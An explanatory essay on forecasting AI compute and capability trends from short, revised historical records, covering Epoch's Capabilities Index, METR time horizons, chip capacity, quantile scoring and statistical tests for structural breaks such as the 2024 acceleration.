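# Building forecast scenarios for AI compute and capability from short, changing historical records

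## What the historical record contains and what a scenario is

Forecasts of AI progress mostly extend a few measured series: the computation used to train the largest models, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, and the best models' test scores. People who build data centres, plan electricity grids or write regulation need forecasts that look some way ahead. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. A planner in mid-2026 may well have to estimate what the best models will be able to do in mid-2028 and how much computation they will need.

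The historical record is short. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's summary measure of model capability, has no public scores for models from before 2023, and the first frontier model it covers is OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023. A forecast of eight quarters therefore rests on a little over three years of data, or thirteen quarterly changes. That is long enough for only one full two-year period without overlap. Epoch AI once extended the index back to December 2021, but warned that the values from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The pace of growth also changed during 2024, so part of even the shorter record may be a poor guide to the next two years.

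Several scenario methods come from electricity forecasting, where the historical records are longer and more stable. *Probabilistic Electric Load Forecasting* (Xie, 2016) uses thirty years of hourly temperatures to generate possible future weather for a North Carolina utility. Apart from slow warming, one January there is a reasonable stand-in for another, but AI progress in one quarter is a less reliable guide to the next.

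### Scenarios, intervals and stories

A scenario is one possible future path of a series, with a value for every time step from today to the end of the forecast period. For example, a two-year scenario for the ECI in quarterly steps is a sequence of eight values. A scenario set is many such paths with probabilities attached (often equal ones), which can be used to calculate ranges and percentiles. One simple way to make a path is to take a real stretch of the past and move it to another date or starting level, which is called a shifted history.

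Several other things are also called forecasts, and a single analysis can contain more than one of them. Using ECI data of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI drew a straight line through the reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) that held the top score on release. The line rises 14 points a year and reaches 169.95 on 1 January 2027. That number is a point forecast, a single value with no indication of how wrong it might be. Epoch also gives a 90% prediction interval for the same date, from 166.2 to 176.4. If the assumptions hold, the score of the next record-setting model should fall in that range nine times in ten. Epoch also computes a 90% confidence interval for the trend's growth rate.

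People often confuse the last two. Epoch starts both from a bootstrap, which means drawing repeatedly from the observed data, with replacement, to make new samples. It has 500 bootstrap versions of the ECI and refits the line in each. The spread of the 500 slopes gives the confidence interval for the rate. For the prediction interval Epoch adds the scatter of individual models around the line:

F(ECI at date t) = (1/D) × Σ F_ν( (ECI − a − b·t) / s )

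Here D is the number of refits, a and b are the intercept and slope of the line in one refit, s is the typical distance of models from that line, and F_ν is the distribution function of the Student-t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has thicker tails. Each refit contributes a distribution centred on its own line, and the sum averages these distributions. The prediction interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of this average. With unlimited data, the confidence interval would shrink to zero width, but the prediction interval would not, because models would still fall above and below the line. Both intervals assume that the trend stays a straight line.

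A prediction interval also treats each date separately. In one scenario for the next eight quarters, the ECI gains 3.5 points every quarter. In another, it gains nothing for a year and then 7 points a quarter. Both end 28 points higher. These paths are very different for someone whose safety tests take six months to prepare, but an interval for the final date doesn't distinguish them. A forecaster can always compute an interval from a set of scenarios, but building scenarios from intervals requires an extra assumption about how each quarter depends on the last.

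A narrative scenario describes an event that might change growth, such as an export ban in 2027 or a new training method. It usually has no probability attached and often no value for each quarter. To include one in a scenario set, a forecaster has to write down the path it implies and then assign it a probability, mostly by judgement.

### The series

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, a factor of roughly 10,000 among the top five models. Most of the values for individual models are outside estimates, which Epoch AI labels by confidence in a July 2026 table. GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is labeled "likely", and GPT-5's 6.6 × 10²⁵ is "speculative". Only a handful of models since GPT-4 have raised the compute record, and the table has no estimate for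 any ECI leader released after GPT-5. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is listed at 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, also a speculative estimate. If the compute record appears flat after Grok 4, a lack of disclosure would explain that at least as well as a lack of growth.

The compute and capability records also follow different models. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly six times the estimate for GPT-5, but its ECI score is 137.6, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

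Chip capacity is the combined computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter. Unlike a record high, it can fall from one quarter to the next. The series has only about fourteen quarterly values from the start of 2023 to mid-2026. Epoch AI reports that capacity has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after growing by a factor of roughly 6 in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip arrived and ChatGPT drove up demand. Calculating the total requires multiplying the sales of each chip type by its performance, so a correction to either changes the series.

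Training-data size is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model sees in training. It has the thinnest record of the five series, and Epoch's dashboard gives no growth rate for it. For models with published designs, it can be estimated from training compute using a common rule of thumb, which is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 22 billion parameters at a time, and Epoch estimates its training compute at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that compute by six times 22 billion gives about 36 trillion tokens. Closed frontier models can't be estimated this way when their parameter counts are secret, as they normally are. It is also unclear which tokens to count, because developers repeat some text, generate some of it with other models, and increasingly train on the model's own attempts at tasks.

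*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate the ECI, which nobody observes directly, from benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and most are informative only for a short time because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. Ho and colleagues assume that each model has one capability number, that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and that the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. They then find the numbers that best fit all the observed scores, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. However, the method assumes that one number captures capability, which Ho and colleagues call over-simplified.

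By July 2026, the index drew on more than 50 benchmarks and covered 168 models, each with at least four benchmark results. Only 17 models had taken the lead since GPT-4. The scale is arbitrary and, according to Epoch AI, fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, with everything else placed relative to those two.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures something easier to picture. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019. The suite now has around 230 tasks, lasting from one second to over 20 hours, and each model typically makes eight attempts at each. METR then fits, for each model separately:

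chance of success = σ( β × (log h − log t) ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. If t equals h the bracket is zero and the chance is one half, as the definition requires. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so with β = 1 it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The number of data points is again small. METR's March 2026 appendix covers 20 models, and Poleg's *Old/New* counts 26 in a later results file, some of which were never at the frontier. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on one of the updates, notes that METR's first suggestion of a faster trend in 2024 was based on six data points.

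### Old values change

Someone who downloads either capability series twice, a few months apart, will get two different histories.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The earlier procedure penalized steep slopes, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task, so their horizons came out too high. For weak models, the error tended to go the other way. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, so it slightly reduced both the estimated growth rate and the latest level. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or about two months of progress at the original seven-month doubling time.

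Reasonable analytic choices matter about as much as mistakes. METR recalculated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these results were strictly better than the real ones. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks makes the best-fitting curve steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. Opus 4.6 is an extreme case because it was near the upper limit of the task suite, where few long tasks constrain the curve, but the newest frontier model will often be in that position.

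Epoch's scores also change because the index fits all models and benchmarks jointly, so a new benchmark result for one model can shift the score of another whose own results have not changed. In an early edition, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.03. By July 2026 the scores were 153.43 and 153.75, and the order had reversed. These shifts are small compared with the whole rise since 2023, but not compared with a single quarter's gain, which is typically around 3 points. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 never change because they define the scale, so their stability is not evidence of precision.

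### Logarithms, steps and uneven dates

Compute and time horizons grow by multiplication. A series that goes 100, 500, 2,500 grows fivefold each time, but it looks like it is accelerating because it gains 400 and then 2,000. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the same values are 2.0, 2.7 and 3.4, so both steps are 0.7. Forecasters therefore take logarithms before they look for a trend, because constant percentage growth becomes a straight line and a change in the growth rate becomes a bend. Logarithms also let them apply past changes to a series that has since grown much larger. If the series now stands at a million, multiplying it by five again is at least a coherent guess, whereas adding 2,000 would be meaningless.

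The ECI does not need a log transform because it already behaves approximately like a logarithmic scale. Epoch intends equal gains to mean equal improvement anywhere on the scale, and when it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon.

A frontier series gives the best value reached by each date, so it never falls. Because developers improve their models continuously but release them on particular days, the series stays flat until a release beats the record, then jumps. The flat stretches vary widely in length. GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, OpenAI's o1 for 98, and the median lead since GPT-4 has been about seven weeks. Release dates depend on safety testing, chip supply, competitors' plans and marketing, and the series excludes unreleased models, however good they are.

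Taking the highest of many uncertain scores also tends to overstate the frontier slightly, because a model whose score is overestimated by chance is more likely to hold the record than one whose score is underestimated. Epoch AI applies no significance threshold, and some changes of leader are well within the margin of error.

### Thirteen quarterly gains

One way to handle uneven dates is to record the frontier at the end of each calendar quarter and take the differences. This can be done for the ECI with the table that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced on 8 July. The starting level is GPT-4's score of 125.8. Each quarter's level is the highest score among all models released by the end of that quarter, rounded to one decimal place, and the change is that level minus the previous quarter's.

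| Quarter | Leader at the end | Frontier ECI | Gain | Gain in September edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Q3 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Q4 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Q1 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Q2 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Q3 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Q4 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Q1 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
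| Q2 2025 | o3-pro | 148.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Q3 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Q4 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Q1 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Q2 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 |

The fourth column is the data set for all later calculations. It sums to 36.7 points, against 36.3 in the September edition.

The last value in the data set, a gain of 4.6 points, is flawed because it compares scores from two editions of Epoch AI's table. It subtracts GPT-5.4 Pro's July score of 157.9 from Claude Fable 5's September score of 162.5. By September, Epoch AI had raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score to 158.55, so about 0.6 of the 4.6 points comes from re-estimation rather than progress. The gain is 3.9 using only the September table and 3.4 using only the July table, where Fable 5 scores 161.0, just below GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3. The data set keeps 4.6 so that results from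 different methods stay comparable, but any conclusion that relies heavily on the last quarter should take the two lower figures into account.

Quarterly gains also depend on which quarter a model's date falls in. The July table dates the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 25 March 2025, and the September table dates it to 31 March. A date of 1 April would have changed the gains for the first two quarters of 2025 from 2.2 and 3.1 to 0 and 5.3.

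### Stationarity, dependence and breaks

A series is stationary if its average, its spread and its dependence on its own past do not change over time. Repeated rolls of one die are stationary. The ECI level isn't, since it keeps rising. This is the main reason for working with gains, which may vary around a fixed average even when the level climbs steadily. Most ways of reusing past data assume that something is stationary, and it helps to identify what that is in each case.

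Dependence over time means that one value helps predict the next. Daily temperatures are dependent, since hot days usually follow hot days, but they can still be stationary after adjusting for the season. Building scenarios from single past quarters drawn at random destroys the dependence between quarters. The block bootstrap preserves short-term dependence by drawing runs of consecutive observations.

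A structural break is a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series. In the series 10, 11, 12, 20, 21, 22, the level jumps once and then growth of 1 per period resumes. In the series 10, 11, 12, 15, 18, 21, the growth rate changes from 1 to 3 per period. A change in growth rate makes a forecast far less accurate than a single jump in level does, because the error grows every period. It also forces the forecaster to choose an estimation window, the stretch of past data used to estimate the current trend.

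In a short record, it is hard to tell whether each quarter's gain depends on the last or the average gain has shifted. Across all thirteen quarterly ECI gains, the correlation between one quarter and the next is about 0.5, which suggests that slow quarters follow slow ones and fast quarters follow fast ones. Without the first four quarters, the correlation is almost exactly zero, so perhaps the gains never depended on each other and the average simply rose from about 0.3 points a quarter to about 4. Nine values are too few to tell which explanation is right, because the standard error of such a correlation is around a third. Another year like 2023 belongs in the scenario set if slow quarters come in runs, but probably doesn't if the average has risen permanently.

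### Scoring a set of percentiles

To compare methods one needs a measure that rewards a good spread as well as a good middle. The quantile score does this (the formula also goes by the name of pinball loss). Let p be the level of a percentile as a fraction, so 0.9 for the 90th, let q be the forecast value of that percentile and y the outcome. Then, as Xie gives it:

- if y is below q, the score is (1 − p) × (q − y)
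- otherwise the score is p × (y − q)

The score is the average penalty over all the percentiles in the forecast, and over all dates if there are several. Lower is better. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 if the outcome is one point above the forecast value q, and 0.1 if it is one point below. With this nine-to-one ratio, a forecaster does best by setting q where outcomes exceed it one time in ten, which is the definition of a 90th percentile.

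Suppose somebody had forecast the gain for the second quarter of 2026 with a 10th percentile of 1, a median of 3 and a 90th percentile of 7. The outcome in the data set is 4.6. The 10th percentile scores 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.36, the median 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.80, and the 90th, which lies above the outcome, 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.24. The average is 0.47. Here is the same forecast beside a narrower and a much wider one with the same median, and with a second possible outcome for comparison:

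| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | Score if the gain is 4.6 | Score if the gain is 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 0, 3, 15 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The wide forecast contains both outcomes but scores worst both times, so vagueness doesn't improve a forecast's score. The narrow one loses when the outcome is 4.6 and wins easily when it is 3.0. A single quarter can therefore make an overconfident method look excellent. Forecasters usually address this by scoring many hindcasts, which are forecasts made with only the data available at a past date and then compared with what followed. Thirteen quarters of data allow only a few hindcasts. The shortage is worst in the tail, the part of the distribution that holds its rare, extreme values. Outcomes should exceed a well-placed 95th percentile once in twenty quarters, and the ECI record is still shorter than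 that.

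## How to tell whether a trend has changed

The ECI frontier gained about 0.3 points a quarter up to March 2024 and about 4 points a quarter after that. Treating all thirteen quarters as one steady process gives an average of 2.8 points a quarter, which fits neither period. But a steady process also has fast and slow stretches by chance, so the different averages alone don't show that the trend changed.

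A structural break in level or slope (the growth rate) is easy to confuse with three other patterns. In a gradual change, the rate drifts without changing on any particular date. An outlier is a single unusual value with no effect on later ones, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in the training-compute record. Noise is ordinary variation around a steady rate.

| Pattern | Gain in each of six quarters |
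|---|---|
| Noise | 3, 4, 2, 3, 4, 2 |
| Outlier | 3, 3, 9, −3, 3, 3 |
| Break in level | 3, 3, 9, 3, 3, 3 |
| Break in slope | 3, 3, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Gradual change | 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |

The outlier and the break in level look the same until the fourth quarter, when the outlier reverses. They are harder to tell apart in a frontier series because it can't fall. If the 9 comes from one overestimated score, the recorded gains are 3, 3, 9, 0, 0, 3, which look like a breakthrough followed by stagnation. The last two rows of the table look alike for longer, but extending them for two years leads to gains of 6 a quarter in one case and 15 in the other.

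### Testing a date chosen in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. For the ECI gains it works like this:

1. Fit one average to all the quarters, square each quarter's distance from it and add up the squares. The total is 59.9.
2. Split the quarters at the chosen date, fit a separate average to each part and add up the squares again. A split after March 2024 gives 0.9 for the first four quarters and 21.5 for the last nine, or 22.4 in all.
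3. Compare the improvement with the error that remains:

F = [ (S − S₁ − S₂) / k ] / [ (S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k) ]

Here S is the total from the first step, S₁ and S₂ are the totals for the two parts, n is the number of observations and k is the number of values fitted to each part. With n = 13 and k = 1, F is 37.5 divided by 22.4/11, or 18.4. If the average never changed and the noise is independent and roughly normal, F exceeds 4.84 5% of the time. To test whether the slope of a line through the levels changed, the analyst fits lines instead of averages and sets k to 2.

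The threshold is valid only if the date comes from outside the data, and here it came from looking at the table. September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, is a better choice. Comparing the five quarters before that release with the eight from then on gives an F of 12.6, still far above the threshold. But people chose that release as a turning point partly because they knew what followed.

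The starting point of the record also exaggerates the contrast. The ECI series begins with GPT-4, an unusually large advance that took competitors nearly a year to beat. Any record that starts just after a large jump is likely to begin with a flat stretch. The three opening zeros all reflect the same wait, but the test counts them as three separate pieces of evidence.

Squared errors also help to compare the patterns in the table. A quarterly gain that grows steadily, by about a third of a point each quarter, leaves a total squared error of 39.7. A constant rate with a one-off jump in the second half of 2024 leaves 30.5, and a higher rate from April 2024 leaves 22.4. A higher rate combined with a jump leaves only 7.7, but it uses three averages and two dates to describe thirteen numbers. The forecast depends on whether the gains of 6.6 and 6.1 in late 2024 were a one-off. If they were, the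 average since the break is 3.3 points a quarter, which adds 26 points in two years. If they are part of the new rate, the average is 4.0, which adds 32.

### Searching for the date

Most analysts don't know the date of a change in advance, so they try many dates and keep the one that fits best. This search makes a false alarm more likely. If the thirteen gains are shuffled at random, a split after the fourth quarter reaches an F of 18.4 in about 0.3% of the possible orders, but at least one split anywhere in the record reaches it in about 1.5%. The risk is still small, but it is five times as high. The real risk is higher still if fast quarters tend to follow fast ones, because shuffling removes that tendency.

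Searching for the date of a break requires a higher threshold than testing a known date. For a change in one average in a long series, the 5% threshold for F is 3.84 at a known date and between 8 and 9 when the analyst searches the middle 70% of the record. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended this approach to several breaks. Their procedure sets a minimum length for each period, often 15% of the record, and finds the dates that leave the smallest total squared error for one break, two breaks and so on. It then tests whether each additional break improves the fit by more than a search would by chance. On the ECI gains it stops at one break, because the best additional split has an F of about 5, below the threshold of about 10.

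A common alternative is to penalise complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + p × ln(n)

where S is now the squared error that remains and p is the number of fitted values, including dates. Lower is better. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) replaces the last term with 2p, a smaller penalty for all but the shortest records. An analyst calculates the criterion for each number of breaks and keeps the lowest. With at least two quarters in every period, the ECI gains give:

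| Breaks | Quarters in each period | Squared error | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 59.9 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 4, 9 | 22.4 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 5, 2, 6 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2, 6 | 8.7 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 4.2 | 8.5 |

The model with the lowest BIC has four breaks in just over three years, which is far too many to be credible. The BIC penalty was designed for long records, and it counts each break date as one ordinary fitted value even though the date was found by searching. When the periods between breaks last only two or three quarters, some set of dates will nearly always fit closely.

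Small samples can also hide real breaks. The quarterly ECI gains vary by about 1.4 points around their two averages. With four quarters before a known date and nine after it, a rise of 1.8 points a quarter (7 a year) would pass the 5% threshold a little less than half the time. Waiting for more data has limited benefit. If the pace since April 2024 now fell from 4 points a quarter to 3, the old pace would still be estimated from only nine quarters, with a standard error of about 0.55. Even with unlimited new quarters, the drop would be only 1.8 standard errors, just under the usual threshold of 2.

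### The 2024 break in two capability series

Epoch AI applied piecewise regression to an extended ECI history of 149 models, from December 2021 to December 2025. The models that set records provide 17 points. Epoch fitted two lines that meet at a date τ:

ECI = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before τ and b + c after it. Epoch tried 5,000 dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the record and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The slope rises at that date from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.85, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration. The same kind of analysis on METR's time horizons gave a 40% acceleration in October 2024, enough to cut a doubling time of seven months to five.

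The bend lowers the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch converts these differences into evidence ratios of 13.5 and 5.7 in favour of the bend. In 2,000 bootstrap samples of the frontier points, the bent line had the lower AIC 90% of the time and the lower BIC about 80% of the time. But these comparisons count the bend's date as one fitted value. If searching for the date should count as three, the AIC advantage falls from 5.2 to 1.2 and the straight line has the lower BIC. The fit also treats the points' distances from the line as independent. If the gains are random and accumulate, one unusually good quarter raises all later levels, and the series can easily bend without any change in its underlying rate.

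Epoch AI's 90% ranges are wide, running from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for its date. Only six record-setting models came before the best-estimate date, and four of them appeared between December 2021 and March 2022. The estimated scores of those four rise from 104 to 119, with uncertainty ranges 18 to 33 points wide. The frontier gained about 4 points a year from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to Claude 3 Opus, but less than 1 if the measurement starts from GPT-4. Epoch AI says that leaving out the data from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions. An acceleration does appear either way, but its size depends heavily on where the record begins.

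An April date is compatible with reasoning models having caused the change, even though the range ends before the first ones came out on 12 September 2024. Epoch's formula requires its two lines to meet, so it can't represent a jump. If reasoning models raised the frontier by 4 points at once and increased its growth from 6 to 14 points a year, the lines from before and after the jump would cross in March 2024, half a year before it happened. A fit without jumps would put the bend near there.

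### Comparing curves by how well they predict

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) allows for such a jump and judges curves by their errors on data they haven't yet been fitted to. It uses four measures. The first two are the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch built the third from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and practice papers for a US competition. The fourth comes from WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts, without external tools, to submit working machine-learning code.

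Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, with t as the number of years since its first observation:

| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | one line or two joined lines, chosen by BIC |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 |
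| Exponential | a + b·eᶜᵗ |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

The last curve reaches infinity at a finite time, t₀. Even an exponential is extreme for METR's measure. Epoch took the logarithm of the horizon first, so the horizon itself would grow as an exponential of an exponential.

To test how well the curves forecast, Epoch starts with a training window of at least four or five points, fits all eight curves to it and measures their errors on later data. It then adds one observation to the window and repeats. The first windows end in January 2024 for METR, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch measured errors on the next point and over 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and it chose six months as the main test before comparing the results. Fitting noise in past data doesn't help a flexible curve on this test and usually makes its forecasts worse, so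 even a hyperbola that matches every past score does poorly if it overshoots the next six months.

Frequent releases can distort such comparisons, so Epoch prepared each measure in four ways: record-setting models only, the main numbered releases of three large developers, the daily best score, and a daily series with straight lines between records. To check how much the winning curve depended on particular data, Epoch repeated the comparison after removing single observations or blocks holding a tenth of the daily data. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. Epoch calls this an approximation rather than a formal test.

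On the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. This agrees with Epoch AI's estimates from later data, which were 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models and 6 for models without reasoning. The conclusion that progress had accelerated held under all four ways of preparing the data. However, several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence against a single straight line is much stronger than the evidence for any one replacement.

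On WeirdML V2, a single line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed recent training at tasks like these, which allow few attempts and no tools. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a break. The three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

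The comparison between curves has less evidence behind it than the number of windows suggests, because neighbouring ECI windows share almost all their data. The windows run from June 2024 to early 2026, which is fewer than four separate six-month periods. The reasoning split also uses a label that nobody could have applied in June 2024, when there were no public reasoning models. It describes the past well, but a forecaster could have used it only after reasoning models had appeared and someone had recognised them as a new kind of model.

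### How quickly a detector would notice

In their paper on the method behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues tested whether fitting a bend to the capability trend could give early warning of an acceleration. They simulated histories in which capability grows steadily and then, for example, doubles its pace at the start of 2027. A typical history has 600 models and 30 benchmarks. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and scores below 5% or above 95% are discarded. The detector uses only the remaining scores to estimate capability, find the frontier and fit two joined lines. It reports an acceleration when the later slope exceeds the earlier one by a set factor.

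The method detected a doubling of growth within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models accelerated. Surprisingly, quadrupled growth took nearly as long to detect as doubled growth.

The detector's main weakness is false alarms. In histories without acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose that an analyst thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the pace of progress has just doubled, and that the detector never misses a real case. After an alarm, the chance is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40%, which justifies little more than a closer look. Ho and colleagues call their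 method ad hoc and recommend combining the alarm with other evidence.

On real data, the same procedure found that the index's growth rate rose in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on the original scale. This 1.95-fold increase is just short of the analysis's twofold threshold. The result closely matches Epoch's ECI result, but the two analyses use largely the same benchmark scores, so together they count as little more than one piece of evidence.

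### A slowdown in new chip capacity

Trends can also slow down. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that yearly growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had fallen from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024. On a logarithmic scale, the slope fell by about half, and the doubling time rose from under five months to nine.

The period before the break is very short. Its four quarterly values from 2023 give only three quarter-to-quarter changes, and a single late shipment can move any of them. The later period is longer, but its trend is still uncertain. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia only recently began shipping its next generation, Rubin. A forecaster who treats the lull as a lasting change in the trend will project slow growth just as the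 new chips arrive in volume.

The same event is harder to see in a running total. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total available capacity of AI chips had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, a single rate covering both the surge and the slower years. A total also responds slowly. Suppose quarterly sales had long grown sixfold a year, then suddenly slowed to 2.5-fold. The total would grow about 3.6 times in the first year after the slowdown, 2.8 times in the second and 2.6 times in the third. Because a sharp break in sales appears as a gradual change in the total, it makes sense to look for breaks in the quarterly additions.

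### Whether the scale itself bends

Capability has no physical unit like the operations per second used for chip capacity, so a trend that is straight on one scale can bend on another. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which scratches which. Diamond at 10 is harder than corundum at 9, but the step between them is much larger than the step from 8 to 9. Similarly, benchmark results show fairly well which of two models is better, but the size of the gap depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI's index, the ECI, assumes for every benchmark. Other rising curves could stretch the scale differently. Epoch AI notes that ECI values don't rise in proportion to benchmark accuracy. Critics argue that no scale for AI capability is privileged, so a statement such as "progress nearly doubled" describes the index and can't be extended to capability in general.

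A more specific version of the objection is that the mix of tests may have shifted towards the strengths of the newest models, which would make their scores rise faster than a broader measure of ability. At least 15 of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used first appeared between April 2024 and June 2025, and many new tests from that period involve coding, mathematics or long tasks, which suit reasoning models. METR's suite similarly combines very short software tasks with much longer ones, and the frontier moved from the short tasks to the long ones. The ECI and METR breaks could then share a cause in the design of the tests, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of a real change in trend than it seems.

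If the scale is stretched above a certain score, every group of models should appear to improve faster after reaching that score, whatever the date. Models with openly published weights reached this range later than the closed frontier, but they moved through it faster. In Epoch AI's extended table, the best open score rose 11 points in a year, from 116.6 in July 2023 to 127.7 in July 2024. The overall frontier took about two years to climb from 118.6, with GPT-3.5, to 127.3, with an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. So progress in that part of the scale isn't always slow. The comparison is rough, because the early scores are very uncertain and open developers could copy methods that others had already found. It also doesn't address the possibility that the mix of tests favours reasoning models in particular.

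Ho and colleagues also refitted their index 100 times, each time leaving out randomly chosen benchmarks. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as their main estimate, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. A few odd benchmarks are therefore unlikely to explain the overall rise. The refits are weaker evidence about whether the growth rate changed, because removing benchmarks at random roughly preserves the balance between old and new ones.

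For METR's measure, a closer examination comes from Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve f that can never fall:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is the ability of one AI system, and β and f are common to all 26 systems. Across 228 tasks, difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less added ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

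The flexible curve and the straight line were both tested on tasks kept out of the fit. The 79 task families were divided into five groups, and each group was predicted from the other four. The flexible curve had the better average on all twelve scoring measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

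This distortion doesn't explain the 2024 acceleration, and if anything it should have had the opposite effect. In the METR values that Epoch used, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about 30 minutes, so the frontier was crossing the easy stretch before the break. Steady gains in ability should have made the horizon grow unusually fast before the break and more slowly afterwards, but Epoch found faster growth afterwards.

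Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and their fit doesn't use release dates. They also plotted the ability values α directly, and after stretching and shifting, these almost coincide with the logarithms of METR's published horizons for frontier systems (R² = 0.996). The bend in METR's plot therefore doesn't depend on converting ability into human minutes. It still depends on the chosen tasks and on measuring ability by the odds of success, so this is only a partial reply to the critics. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relation between time and difficulty may flatten or steepen again once the suite includes longer tasks.

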